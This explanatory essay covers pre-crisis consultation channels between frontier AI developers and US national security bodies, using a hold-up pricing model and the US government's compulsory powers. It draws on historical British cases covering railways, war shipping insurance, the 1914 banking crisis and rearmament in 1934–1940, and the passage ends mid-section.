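# Consultation between AI developers and national security bodies before a crisis

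## What a standing channel is, and why its terms are hard to fix in advance

A standing channel is a permanent arrangement through which a company and a national security body deal with each other before an emergency. It may be a committee, a liaison office, a testing agreement or a contract. Governments have kept such channels with railways, shipowners and airlines, and since 2024 the United States has been opening them with the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. The aim is to settle the terms of cooperation (what each side will supply, permit, pay and disclose, and when) while there is still time to negotiate them.

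The companies are frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. "National security bodies" means military departments, intelligence agencies and the civilian offices that test or coordinate on their behalf. In the American cases, the most important is the Defense Department, or the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War.

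Each side has things the other cannot easily get. Developers have the models, the engineers who know how to change them, and knowledge of how they fail. Agencies have intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse the models, the legal authority to act on it, and the missions in which a model might matter. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, gives rough estimates of how far developers can secure their models without agencies, using a scale from the research institute RAND. A developer spending its own money could reach level 3, enough against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and level 4 in two or three. Level 5, enough against a state with a billion-dollar budget, would take at least five years and the active help of national security agencies, because a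 company cannot run counterintelligence or a classified site on its own. Several of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, so they may overstate how much more security developers need to buy, but it is harder to dispute that developers and agencies have different abilities.

The Salt Typhoon intrusion into US telecommunications networks, which became public in 2024, shows what happens when government and industry don't combine what they know. According to *Convening Before the Crisis*, a Just Security article that argues for a permanent public-private forum, the government held intelligence that the carriers needed, while the carriers had found the first signs of intrusion but could not interpret them without the government. The article also describes what officials usually do without a standing channel. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline,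 senior officials met among themselves, telephoned the executives they already knew and tried to reconcile everyone's interests as they went. Such calls can be quick if the right person answers, but they don't set terms for the next emergency.

### Four kinds of channel

Channels differ mainly in how much they oblige participants to do. An advisory committee imposes no obligations. Executives and officials meet to exchange views, and in the process they get to know each other and learn of some disagreements early. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council held such meetings for American industry and government from 2006.

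Under an information-sharing arrangement, companies and government exchange specific facts, such as signs of an intrusion or the details of an incident. Companies need legal protection to take part, because reporting a weakness may give evidence to a regulator or a potential plaintiff, and sharing data with competitors may violate antitrust law. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides that protection for cyber threat data. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, part of the federal cybersecurity agency, plans operations and shares threat information with companies.

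Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government body examine a model. This is called pre-release testing when it happens before the model is available to the public. The US office responsible for it is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. A testing agreement can leave open what happens if the testers object to what they find, and that omission can matter more than any of the agreement's terms.

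A supply contract with an activation trigger goes furthest, because it is the only kind of channel in which the parties write the crisis itself into the terms. The supplier promises a service at a price, and both sides agree on the event or decision that obliges it to deliver. For example, an airline might agree to hand over a set number of aircraft within a set number of hours of a named official's order.

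How long a channel lasts is separate from how much it obliges its participants to do. The Trump administration ended the Advisory Council in March 2025 as part of a general effort to shrink the bureaucracy and, in Just Security's account, not because the council had failed. The Collaborative survived the same cuts because Congress had written it into statute. The administration's proposed replacement for the council, published in July 2026, omits the liability protections that companies had relied on and requires the Department of Homeland Security to approve who takes part.

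A statute doesn't fully solve the problem either. The information-sharing act reached its ten-year limit and lapsed in September 2025, was revived by a stopgap, lapsed again, and was restored retroactively in February 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported a further extension to 11 December 2026. A company lawyer deciding whether to approve a disclosure has to guess whether the act's protection will still be in force when someone sues.

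### Four tests

Four questions bring out whether a channel did its work.

- Did terms exist when the two sides needed them? A general promise of help does not count. Terms are something that an official who was not at the original meeting could read and apply.
- Did the two sides use the terms? An agreement can sit in a drawer while ministers and chief executives improvise.
- Did both sides keep to them, on limits of use and secrecy as well as on price?
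- Did both stay in the arrangement afterwards? A bargain that delivers once and then drives the supplier away leaves the state worse placed for the next emergency.

A channel can pass some of these and fail others. For example, a company might honour a contract fully throughout a war and then refuse to renew it. A channel that has never been through an emergency offers evidence on the first question and the last, but almost none on whether either side would use the terms or keep to them under pressure.

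### Why two well-meaning sides clash

A developer's motives are broadly commercial. It has to earn revenue, keep the trust of customers abroad, retain staff who could leave for a competitor if they object to a contract, and get some assurance that it will not be liable when a model fails while someone else is using it. A national security body's motive is public service. It has to carry out a mission that elected leaders have set, keep decisions inside a chain of command, and protect its secrets. These labels describe what each organisation has to answer for rather than what motivates the people in it, since plenty of engineers want to serve their country and plenty of officials have careers to look after.

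Suppose an agency learns from a source inside a foreign intelligence service that the service has broken into a developer's network. The agency may want to watch the intruders for a month, because any sudden response would expose the source. The developer wants to remove them immediately and may be obliged to warn its customers and investors. Gekker and colleagues describe the general conflict, in which agencies have to protect sources and methods while companies have to protect their competitive position and freedom to operate.

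Limits on use produce a similar clash. A developer that forbids certain military uses is protecting its reputation and its staff's goodwill, and perhaps acting on its convictions. But a commander cannot plan an operation around a supplier who may object halfway through. The Pentagon prefers an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use an AI system for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. This clause was at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026.

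Regular meetings would help with such conflicts, because each side would at least know what the other was going to ask for. But some of the difficulty would remain even if the two sides understood each other completely, and a small calculation shows why.

### The hold-up problem, in invented units

The figures here are made up. Suppose a developer can build a secured service that only the state would want, such as a hardened copy of its model on a classified network. Building it in advance costs 40, and running it in a crisis costs another 10. In that crisis it is worth 100 to the state. The gain after costs is therefore 50, and the two sides need only agree on a price that divides it. Assume for now that both are sure the crisis will come.

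| Price paid in the crisis | Developer's result (price minus 50) | State's result (100 minus price) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, compelled at running cost | −40 | 90, if the service exists |
| 70, agreed beforehand | 20 | 30 |
| 95, charged by a sole supplier | 45 | 5 |

If the state has the power to take the service at running cost, the developer loses the 40 it spent on building. A developer that expects this will not build, and the state will get nothing instead of 90. If the state has no such power and no other supplier, the developer can ask for 95, and the state will pay because a gain of 5 is better than nothing. Agreeing on a price of 70 beforehand leaves both sides with a comfortable gain.

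The agreed price has to hold during the crisis, but by then the 40 is already spent, so the developer is better off supplying at any price above 10 and the state is better off buying at any price below 100. The state could save up to 60 by forcing the price down, and the developer could gain 25 by holding out for 95. Economists call this hold-up: once one side has invested or has no alternative, the other uses that dependence to reopen the terms. Either side can do this without lying, since the state may need the money elsewhere in a war and the job may turn out riskier than anyone expected.

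The developer considers this risk when deciding whether to invest. It will build only if it expects to end up with at least 50, so it can tolerate some doubt about receiving the agreed 70, but not much. The prospect of future dealings may not restrain the state either. Breaking the agreement saves it 60 now. If no developer ever builds for it again, it loses 30 in each later crisis, so a government gains from keeping the agreement only if it expects more than two later crises, and few officials expect to be in office that long.

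Uncertainty about whether the crisis will come makes the problem worse. If the chance is even, a price of 70, paid only if the crisis comes, no longer covers the cost of building, and the developer would need 90. The state can offer to pay the 40 up front instead, but then the state bears the risk. The developer could still demand 95 in the crisis, and the state would have paid 135 in total for something worth 100.

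The same reasoning applies to terms other than price, though price is the easiest to put in a table. In an emergency, the state gains by dropping a limit on use that it accepted in peacetime, and the developer gains by inventing a new limit.

Gekker and colleagues argue that firms under-invest in the highest level of security because each further layer costs much more while most of the benefit goes to society. They recommend public co-funding and purchase guarantees, and cite a RAND review of US public-private partnerships in which contracts often ran for more than twenty years. Contracts that long are hard to write for AI, because developers replace their models within months and nobody can specify today what a military will need from a model that does not exist yet. The government is also a customer for AI, whereas in older partnerships it was usually the main developer of the technology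 and could build in its requirements from the start.

A channel therefore has to bind the two sides as well as let them talk. They need to talk to learn that the service costs 40 and is worth 100, and without knowing this they would never agree on 70. But monthly committee meetings would not change any of the figures in the table. The figures would change if reopening the terms became expensive, whether through a court that awards the difference, a second supplier, staged payments, or a statute that outlasts the officials who signed.

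### What the US government can compel

The state's compulsory powers are the legal means by which it can take over, direct or exclude a company without the company's consent. These powers determine how close the state can come to the first row of the table, and three of them matter most for AI.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the broadest. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fulfill them first. Title III lets the government fund new capacity through loans, subsidies and purchase commitments. Title VII, among other things, provides for voluntary agreements with industry. The Act therefore gives the government the power to compel the service, a way to pay the 40 in advance, and a legal basis for a standing channel.

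The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Title I combines two different powers. The first, priority, puts the government at the front of the queue for a product the company already sells. Agencies use this routinely, including for software. By default, a company may refuse such an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, so priority alone would not normally get the state a price of 10. The second power lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate its services on conditions he chooses. Governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

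It is unclear whether the government could use the stronger power to remove a developer's limits on use from a model. The government would argue that the model is the same product on different terms. The developer would argue that it sells no model without those limits, so the order would be for a new product, which the act does not clearly authorise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording somewhat favours the government, though less so if the order were to retrain the model. He also points out that the threat to use the power may work without any court ruling on it, and hold-up by the state would usually take this form.

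The act is also not permanent. It lapsed in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of that year's stopgap law, moved the act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the priority power to declared emergencies, though the president would still declare most of them.

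Exclusion works in the opposite direction. A supply-chain-risk designation is a legal finding that shuts a supplier out of defence contracts on security grounds. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) explains the main statute, which defines the risk as an adversary compromising a system to spy on or disrupt it. The Pentagon can also direct its contractors to exclude the supplier. In the invented example, a developer that stood to lose other business worth more than 60 would give way on price even if nobody could compel it to supply.

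Export controls, the third power, restrict who may receive a technology, and can apply to foreigners inside the country as well as buyers abroad. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic said that the government had ordered it to suspend access to two of its models for foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month, according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

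## Railways, shipowners and banks in Britain before 1914

The British government of 1914 had compulsory powers too, at least over the railways. It had also spent several years consulting the industries it would depend on in a war with Germany. Those talks produced plans for the railways and shipping that ministers could put into effect within days, but nothing for the banks. London's financial markets broke down before Britain declared war on 4 August. H. H. Asquith was prime minister throughout, so a change of government cannot explain the different results, but with only three cases, many other explanations remain possible.

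Much of the consultation went through the Committee of Imperial Defence, which Prime Minister Arthur Balfour had set up in 1904. *The Fourth Fighting Service* (Connolly, 2024), a history of British economic warfare, compares it to a modern National Security Council. The committee's sub-committees could bring in businessmen as witnesses or members, but most industries dealt with it only when a sub-committee took up their subject.

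### The railways

Section 16 of the Regulation of the Forces Act 1871 allowed a minister, in an emergency, to take possession of any railway in the United Kingdom and give orders to its directors and staff, in return for compensation. Officials were wary of this power, and one, quoted in *Britain's Railways and the State, 1908-21* (Tarran, 2004), feared "unfathomable claims for compensation and damages". In 1888 Parliament passed a narrower law that only let the state demand priority for military traffic, but never repealed the older one.

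The army and the railway companies had been planning together for even longer. In their first joint exercise, in 1865, managers planned how to move 280,000 men to meet an invasion of eastern England. According to Christopher Phillips, in *Civilian Specialists at War*, this took them more than a year and produced a 311-page timetable. In 1870 and 1876 the managers asked, without success, for a single central authority over military traffic. The later War Railway Council met in full only four times between 1897 and 1910. These channels produced good timetables but did not settle who would be in charge in a war or who would pay. In 1905 and 1907 the War Office turned down an industry proposal to hold rolling stock ready for the army in return for a registration fee.

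Worry about food supplies prompted action. In January 1909 Sir Frederic Bolton, a shipowner and chairman of the Lloyd's insurance market, warned Asquith that a war with Germany might close the ports facing the North Sea and the Channel. Food and fuel would have to enter through western ports and cross the country by rail. London received about 8 million tons of coal by sea in 1908, roughly as much as it received by rail, so the railways' extra load would be very large. A sub-committee asked the general managers of the main companies whether the railways could cope if every port from Hull round to Portsmouth closed. The managers reported in the summer of 1911, during a war scare over Morocco and a national rail strike. They said the railways could probably manage if somebody coordinated them, but that otherwise London would soon face famine prices. They again asked for a permanent committee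 of managers.

This time Frank Ree, general manager of the London and North Western Railway, also had an answer to the fear of unlimited claims. He said the companies would accept a pool, in which they would put their net receipts (revenue minus working costs) into a common fund and each draw an agreed share. In November 1912 the government confirmed that if war came it would use the 1871 Act and give control of the railways to a Railway Executive Committee of general managers. The responsible minister told the managers that the government "had no idea of running the railways themselves". A communications board then brought the managers together with officials senior enough to settle most questions on the spot, and by November 1913 the committee's headquarters had almost all of its direct telephone lines.

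Sam Fay of the Great Central Railway later recalled a fellow manager calling the planning "damn nonsense wasting time over something that will never happen". But when war came, the plan worked. On 4 August 1914 the government took control of 130 companies with about 98 per cent of the country's track. Staff went on taking orders from their usual superiors, and the executive committee, under Herbert Walker of the London and South Western Railway, told the companies what the government needed.

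Compensation was less settled than the command structure. Ree had offered a principle, but Tarran shows that the managers did not turn it into terms until 3 August 1914, in a proposal that assumed a short war. The two sides agreed on the wording by 6 August. The state would pay any shortfall in the combined net receipts of all the controlled railways compared with the same period of the previous year. The government added a condition that compensation would shrink if the first half of 1914 turned out worse than the first half of 1913. It would not pay separately for its own traffic.

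The controlled railways had earned about £47 million in 1913, their best year ever. If they earned £30 million in a later year because troop trains had displaced paying passengers, the state would owe them £17 million. If they earned £47 million, it would owe nothing, however many soldiers they had carried. A company could not make money by overcharging the army or lose money by giving it priority, so neither side had reason to haggle over the price of a train. In the terms of the hold-up example, the formula fixed the supplier's profit and left both sides with nothing to renegotiate, at least as long as the war stayed short and prices stayed stable.

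Because the agreements guaranteed the railway companies a profit, the government had to bear any increase in working costs, as Sir Eric Geddes, the minister of transport, told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1920). The companies therefore had little financial reason to economise. Walker had seen the problem within days. In a letter of 9 August 1914, which Geddes later read out (Hansard, 1921), Walker wrote that his committee regarded it as "an obligation of honour" to protect the government from companies that might spend abnormal sums on maintenance. The commitment was probably sincere, but it gave auditors no standard to apply.

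The two sides kept amending the agreement during the war. In April 1915 the companies took on a quarter of the war bonus paid to most of their staff, and in return the government dropped its condition about 1914 receipts. In September 1916 the government extended the guarantee to two years after the end of the war and agreed to pay 4 per cent interest on recent investments that had not yet shown up in the 1913 figures.

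Sources disagree about who got the better of the bargain. By the end of 1918 the state had paid the companies £95 million. Tarran cites estimates that government traffic, valued at civilian rates, was worth £17 million more to the state than it had cost, and an estimate by *The Railway Gazette* of more than £100 million once rates caught up with costs. In February 1921 a government committee under Lord Colwyn reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Spectator* (1921) reported its findings that the companies had gained unforeseen advantages, that the agreements showed "a lamentable lack of precision", and that the state might still owe £150 million for deferred maintenance, wear and tear, and used-up stores. Both could be right, since the first figures measure the traffic the state received during the war and the second measures the repairs it had put off. Each source may also have been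 biased, since the *Gazette* was a trade paper and the committee worked for the government, which would have to pay.

In May 1921 Geddes settled the British companies' claims for £60 million, or £51 million after income tax, according to The Spectator (1921). This was well under half of Colwyn's maximum. By then the government had some leverage, because it was disputing claims and had stopped payments to at least one company, the North British, which had to qualify its dividend as a result. The settlement also formed part of the bill that merged the railways into four large groups. Both sides stayed in the arrangement to the end, but this is little evidence of whether the companies would have chosen to, because they could not leave while the state controlled their lines, and afterwards most of them no longer existed as separate businesses.

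### Insurance for ships and cargoes

Britain imported at least 80 per cent of its wheat, but shipowners without insurance would be tempted to keep their ships in port rather than risk losing them to the German navy. Private insurers could cover some of this risk, though nobody knew how much they would charge in a naval war or whether they would offer cover at all. In 1908 a Treasury committee under Austen Chamberlain rejected every proposal for state insurance that it examined.

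Sir Hubert Llewellyn Smith of the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce and railways, later proposed that the state offer to insure any British ship or cargo for a flat premium of about 10 per cent per voyage. Walter Runciman, then a cabinet minister, objected that owners would bring the worst risks to the state and take the safe ones to private insurers, a problem economists now call adverse selection. An owner facing a 3 per cent risk of capture can probably find private cover for less than 10 per cent, so the owners who accept the state's offer will mostly be those whose risk is above 10 per cent, and the state will lose money on them. The plan let the Admiralty bar very dangerous voyages, which would have reduced the losses but not removed the problem.

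The Committee of Imperial Defence then tried again with a smaller group. Frederick Huth Jackson, a merchant banker, chaired it, and its members included the deputy chairman of Lloyd's and the secretary of the Liverpool shipowners' association. Its terms of reference, printed in the Committee's *Insurance of British Shipping in Time of War*, were to find out whether a practicable scheme could be devised, "without prejudice to the question of policy". In other words, ministers wanted a design ready before they decided whether to use it.

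The group built its scheme on the shipowners' mutual clubs, in which owners already insured one another's vessels. The clubs knew what each ship was worth and routinely settled claims, so no new organisation would be needed when war began. The clubs would issue policies against enemy action, and the state would reinsure 80 per cent of the risk. For voyages that began after the outbreak of war, the state would set the premium, normally between 1 and 5 per cent of the ship's value. The Committee of Imperial Defence recommended that the clubs keep 20 per cent of the premiums and bear all administrative costs.

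In this example, an invented ship is insured for £100,000 at a premium of 2 per cent, but the shares are those of the scheme.

| | State | Club |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the £2,000 premium | £1,600 | £400 |
| Share of the loss if the enemy sinks the ship | £80,000 | £20,000 |

Leaving aside the club's office costs, both sides break even if the enemy sinks one such ship in fifty. Unlike the flat 10 per cent offer, this arrangement stops either side from gaining by shifting losses onto the other. The club keeps a fifth of every bad risk it passes to the state, and if the state set premiums too low, it would lose four times as much as the clubs.

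The outbreak of war would activate the scheme. If a ship was then already at sea, its existing club policy would cover enemy action until it reached its final port and for ten days afterwards, so its captain would not have to wonder whether to turn back. The state would charge nothing for its 80 per cent share. In exchange, an insured ship could not start a voyage the Admiralty forbade, and it had to obey Admiralty orders about routes, ports and stops.

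Far fewer cargoes than ships carried war insurance in peacetime, and there was no equivalent of the clubs for cargoes. The state therefore opened an office that would insure them at a flat rate, and merchants remained free to find cheaper cover elsewhere. According to Hansard, Runciman, who by then ran the Board of Trade, told the Commons that the purpose was to cap private rates. The office's rate started at about 5 per cent and later fell.

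The government announced the scheme to the Commons on 4 August, the day Britain declared war, according to Hansard (1914). An MP soon asked for a flat cargo rate of 1 per cent on all voyages. Runciman declined, but left room for changes as circumstances required. His refusal is some evidence that the state would keep to its own terms in wartime, though the test was small.

The group's members had admitted that they could not forecast the state's losses. They had no experience of how a modern naval war would affect trade, so they assumed in their estimates that the enemy would capture 5 per cent of the steamships that were at sea or in enemy ports when war broke out. They could still write usable terms, because the terms divided losses of any size in fixed shares.

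### The Desart inquiry and the crisis of 1914

Early in 1911 Asquith had sub-committees look at the economic side of a war. One of them, under Lord Desart, studied trade with the enemy, and its report and proceedings survive as the Committee of Imperial Defence's *Trading with the Enemy* (1912). The sub-committee drew on a large panel of financiers and others from the City of London. It had to consider what Germany might do to the financial system, how to protect the City, and how Britain might use financial markets to damage Germany.

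Those aims were in tension. London banks financed much of the world's trade, including trade with Germany, so stopping Germans from paying their debts would also hurt the London firms they owed. The government had heard about the danger before. Sir Robert Giffen, a statistician who had long advised it discreetly on such matters, gave a public lecture in March 1908, which Connolly quotes. He said that war would bring "quite unprecedented calamities and dangers" to every country that shared the system of international credit.

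No plan for the banks followed. The Treasury, the department the bankers most needed, would have had to write and fund one, but it resisted mapping the financial system and planning for its failure. The railway managers had found departments willing to settle details with them, and the shipowners ministers who wanted a workable scheme, whereas the bankers had given evidence to an inquiry about the enemy.

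How bad a failure this was depends partly on how committed the government was to economic warfare, which historians dispute. Nicholas Lambert, in *Planning Armageddon* (2012), argues that the Admiralty had developed a serious strategy for winning quickly by cutting Germany off from the global trading system. If so, the government was preparing to set off a financial shock without having protected its own banks from it. Connolly relies heavily on Lambert but notes that scholars dispute who wrote the Admiralty's various plans. Connolly's account also gives reasons to doubt Lambert's argument, since many senior naval officers resented the idea of enforcing a commercial blockade and the head of the Foreign Office doubted that one would work in the long run. Lambert's well-known description of economic warfare as the "cornerstone of British grand strategy" reflects what one of its promoters was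 arguing for, and is weaker evidence of what the government had decided. If the strategy had less support than Lambert suggests, the Desart inquiry looks more like one of many studies that nobody had to act on.

The crisis began in the last week of July 1914. Much of world trade relied on bills of exchange, promises to pay for goods in a few months' time. A London merchant bank would guarantee a bill for a fee, and other banks would buy it as a safe investment. Once war threatened, foreign customers could no longer send the money they owed. The merchant banks could not meet the claims on their guarantees, and the other banks could not sell the bills they held. On 31 July the London Stock Exchange closed for the first time since it was established in 1801, according to a review of *Saving the City* in the London Review of Books. People queued outside the Bank of England to change notes for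 gold, and by 1 August the Bank had raised its interest rate to 10 per cent.

The government improvised its response over the following week. On 2 August it postponed payment on bills of exchange. It then extended the public holiday of Monday 3 August to keep the banks closed until Friday. On 6 August, according to the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it authorised a general delay of payments, or moratorium, and issued new currency notes of £1 and ten shillings. Few people had expected this. The journalist Hartley Withers wrote in *War and Lombard Street* that if asked in July what a moratorium was, a Londoner would probably have said that there was no such word.

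The improvisation worked well. The banks reopened on 7 August without a run, and the Treasury had to issue only £13 million of the new notes out of a possible £225 million, according to History Today. The Bank of England then bought up the frozen bills, with a state guarantee against any losses, and in August it accepted around 90 per cent of those brought to it. Bank Underground's *The Great War and the Bank of England as Market Maker* (2019) cites an estimate by the historian Richard Roberts that it held up to 40 per cent of all the bills in the City by the end of the month. Some of the ideas came from the bankers, who had proposed that the Bank be allowed to issue more notes and that they deposit their own gold with it. According to Law & Liberty's *The Financial Panic of 1914*, this proposal became the starting point for a much larger government package.

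Financially, the unplanned response to the banking crisis did better than the planned railway agreement. It earned the Treasury a nominal profit of £6.5 million, according to a review in Spear's of Roberts's history, while the railway agreement led to years of argument and another £60 million in payments. But the Stock Exchange stayed shut until January 1915, and the government was lucky that the worst weekend of the crisis ended in a public holiday. The government also took on far more risk than it had with the shipowners, whose clubs bore a fifth of their losses under terms that their own representatives had helped to write. In August the state guaranteed the Bank against all losses on the bills because there was no time to work out anything else.

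### Price and trigger, or compulsion?

The results may have differed because the government could reach terms where it could name a price and the event that would bring them into effect. Insurance fits this explanation well, since the scheme had a range of premiums, a fixed split of losses, and cover that began with the war. The railways fit it less well because, by the end of 1912, both sides knew which decision would activate the arrangement and who would then be in charge, but had only a principle for setting the price. That principle was enough for them to write a formula in about three days.

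The companies may instead have cooperated because the state had compulsory powers and could take their property anyway. The historian David French attributes their cooperation partly to compulsion. In his account, which Tarran discusses, the government lacked the officials to run industry itself, which pushed it towards a mixture of compulsion and industrial self-government. Tarran sees the relationship as essentially contractual once the two sides had agreed on terms, and finds little sign of compulsion before mid-1915.

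The timing suggests that compulsion was not decisive. The state had held the same power over the railways since 1871, but for about forty years this produced no controlling committee and no agreed basis for payment. The managers themselves urged the government to use the stronger Act, because they wanted to run the network as a single system. The power also came with a duty to compensate, so using it was quite different from taking a service at running cost. In 1914 some companies hesitated to sign the formula because they did not want to give up their right to full compensation under the Act, so in that respect the law strengthened their position. The state could hardly have run the railways without the companies, since the Board of Trade "had no staff for the purpose", as a minister later explained (Hansard, 1920).

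Compulsion probably helped with holdouts. A voluntary pool of 130 railway companies could have failed if a few important ones had refused to join, but under the Act the government could have taken control of their lines anyway. Compulsion cannot explain the insurance scheme, which relied on offering shipowners cover they wanted. In the banking crisis the government used compulsion freely and could close the banks and suspend debts within days, but this did not make up for its failure to prepare terms beforehand.

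The price-and-trigger explanation also has a problem, because it turned out to be possible to set a price for the banks. Once the Treasury had to deal with the question, the state agreed within about two weeks to guarantee the Bank's losses on pre-war bills. Officials could have drafted something similar in 1912, perhaps with the banks keeping a share of the losses as the shipping clubs did. A bank that expects a rescue may lend more carelessly, which might have justified keeping such a plan secret but does not explain why the Treasury had not prepared one. The Treasury's lack of interest explains the gap better than any special difficulty in pricing the risk.

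The trigger for a bank rescue plan would have been harder to get right. The railway and insurance plans both took effect on the outbreak of war, which was a clear public event. But financial markets react to the expectation of war. The Stock Exchange closed four days before Britain entered the war, so a bank plan with the same trigger would have started too late.

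## Scientists and motor manufacturers in British rearmament, 1934–1940

Twenty years after the crisis of 1914, Britain was again preparing for a possible war with Germany, and its government now feared bombing most of all. The Air Ministry, which was responsible for the Royal Air Force (RAF), sought outside help from a small committee of scientists, who had very little to sell, and from a group of car makers, who agreed to run state-owned aircraft and engine factories for a fee. Both channels were open years before the war began in September 1939. The scientists' channel, where no money was at stake, produced much less argument about terms. Money can't be the whole explanation, because the scientists also quarrelled and some of the car makers delivered what they had promised.

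### The Tizard committee

In late 1934 Harry Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, helped set up a Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence. Its chairman was Henry Tizard, a chemist who had been a pilot in the First World War. The other members were Wimperis, the physiologist A. V. Hill, who had worked on anti-aircraft gunnery in that war, and the physicist Patrick Blackett, a former naval officer. A. P. Rowe, one of Wimperis's staff, was secretary. They all knew enough about military work to discuss it easily with officers.

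The committee had no power to give orders, but it had quick access to people who did. In early 1935 Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio research station, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. Watson-Watt's assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft would reflect enough of a radio signal to reveal its position. According to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*, the calculation impressed Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was in charge of RAF research, and officials proposed a grant of £10,000, conditional on a successful demonstration. The Royal Society's *Tracking radar* (2019) dates the demonstration to 26 February 1935, about a month after the committee first met. Watson-Watt and Wilkins set up a receiver near a BBC transmitter at Daventry and detected the reflections from a passing bomber.

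The RAF needed to guide its fighters to enemy bombers as well as detect them. Purbeck Radar's *Sir Henry Tizard* credits Tizard's experience as a pilot with making him see this early. In 1936 he persuaded the RAF to test interception methods at Biggin Hill, a fighter station south of London. Most of the radar stations did not exist yet, so ground controllers used substitute reports of the bombers' positions to direct the fighters by radio.

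Tizard suggested a rule that a controller could apply by eye. The controller imagines a straight line on the map from the fighter to the bomber. If the bomber's course makes an angle of 60 degrees with that line, the controller sends the fighter off at 60 degrees to the line, on the same side. The two courses form the equal sides of a triangle, so aircraft flying at the same speed will reach its tip together. In this example, if they start 40 miles apart, each flies 40 miles. A faster fighter would arrive early and could wait. If the bomber turned, the controller would repeat the process with a new line.

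The rule only works if the controller knows where the bomber is now. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers more than three miles a minute, so a report that takes two minutes to arrive is wrong by nearly seven miles. The speed of the reporting therefore mattered as much as the range of the radar. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group at Bawdsey, the radar research centre on the Suffolk coast, to work on this with the RAF. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the group developed the "filter room", where staff compared reports from several stations before passing them to the fighter controllers.

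The IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015) describes the first attempt to demonstrate radar for interception, in 1936, as almost disastrous. The trials at Biggin Hill were only partly successful. Penley's *Early Radar History* recounts that they convinced Tizard that fighters could intercept mass raids by day but not by night. The Germans turned to night bombing in the autumn of 1940, and radar small enough to carry in a night fighter was not effective until 1941. The committee had started work on that problem in 1936 because its own trials and Watson-Watt's forecasts had pointed to it.

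The RAF had observers, telephone lines and operations rooms before it had radar, so historians have often been too generous in giving Dowding and the scientists most of the credit for the air defences of 1940. The existing system also made the scientists' work easier to use, because radar could feed into it and officers could say what they needed from radar.

### The quarrel with Lindemann

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, joined the committee in 1935 with Churchill's backing. He wanted a defence against bombers as much as Tizard did, and neither man had anything to sell. Lindemann supported work on radar but wanted the committee to give much higher priority to other ideas, such as detecting aircraft by infrared radiation and dropping small mines on parachutes in front of bombers. The other members thought these ideas unpromising.

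Lindemann took his complaints to Churchill, who sat on a more senior committee that supervised air defence research, so ministers heard two versions of the same discussions. Lindemann and Tizard had once been friends, which seems to have made matters worse. In the summer of 1936 Hill and Blackett resigned. Lord Swinton, the Secretary of State for Air, then dissolved the committee and re-formed it that autumn without Lindemann.

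Radar development survived the quarrel. Trials did not settle the dispute because the members disagreed about which experiments deserved scarce money and staff, and no single experiment could answer that. Swinton ended the argument by choosing between the members.

### Factories run for a fee

The Air Ministry went to the car makers because the government wanted the RAF's expansion finished by 31 March 1939, according to Ritchie's doctoral thesis, *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, which draws on the companies' own archives. To meet the deadline, officials moved £12 million of planned spending into earlier years, which one account that Ritchie quotes calls "a species of crazy finance". The new figures implied about 4,000 aircraft a year, and the ministry's most senior official, Sir Christopher Bullock, thought the existing industry very unlikely to manage it. He proposed using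 car makers that the Committee of Imperial Defence had already earmarked for war work, although the government had no terms ready to offer them.

Under the shadow factory scheme of 1936, the state would own each plant and a car maker would manage it alongside its ordinary business. The government did not compel firms to take part. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defence, told the Commons that the government had not thought it necessary to seek powers to set priorities within firms (Hansard, 1936).

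The Air Ministry would pay for the buildings, plant, labour and materials (Hansard, 1936), and the firms would receive a management fee. Hansard (1937) gives the amounts. In the first year, a firm would get £5,000 for setting up a factory for airframes (aircraft without their engines) or £24,000 for an engine factory. The one firm that would only assemble engines would get £20,000. Once production began, the fee would be £75 per engine and £200 or £225 per airframe, depending on the type. Firms would also keep a share of any savings below a basic cost. A newspaper report in Papers Past puts that share at half.

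Suppose the basic cost of an engine is £1,500 and the factories make it for £1,300. If the saving is split equally, the firms and the taxpayer each gain £100, and the firms also receive the £75 fee. The railways had no such reason to economise in 1914, because their net receipts were guaranteed. But officials would set the basic cost only after production had begun, so a manufacturer could raise it by spending freely at first and then claim larger savings later.

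In terms of the earlier hold-up example, the state was paying the 40 itself. A car maker had no investment of its own to lose if the orders stopped, and it couldn't use ownership of the plant to demand a better price. But the state would bear almost the whole loss if a factory produced nothing.

### Dividing up an engine

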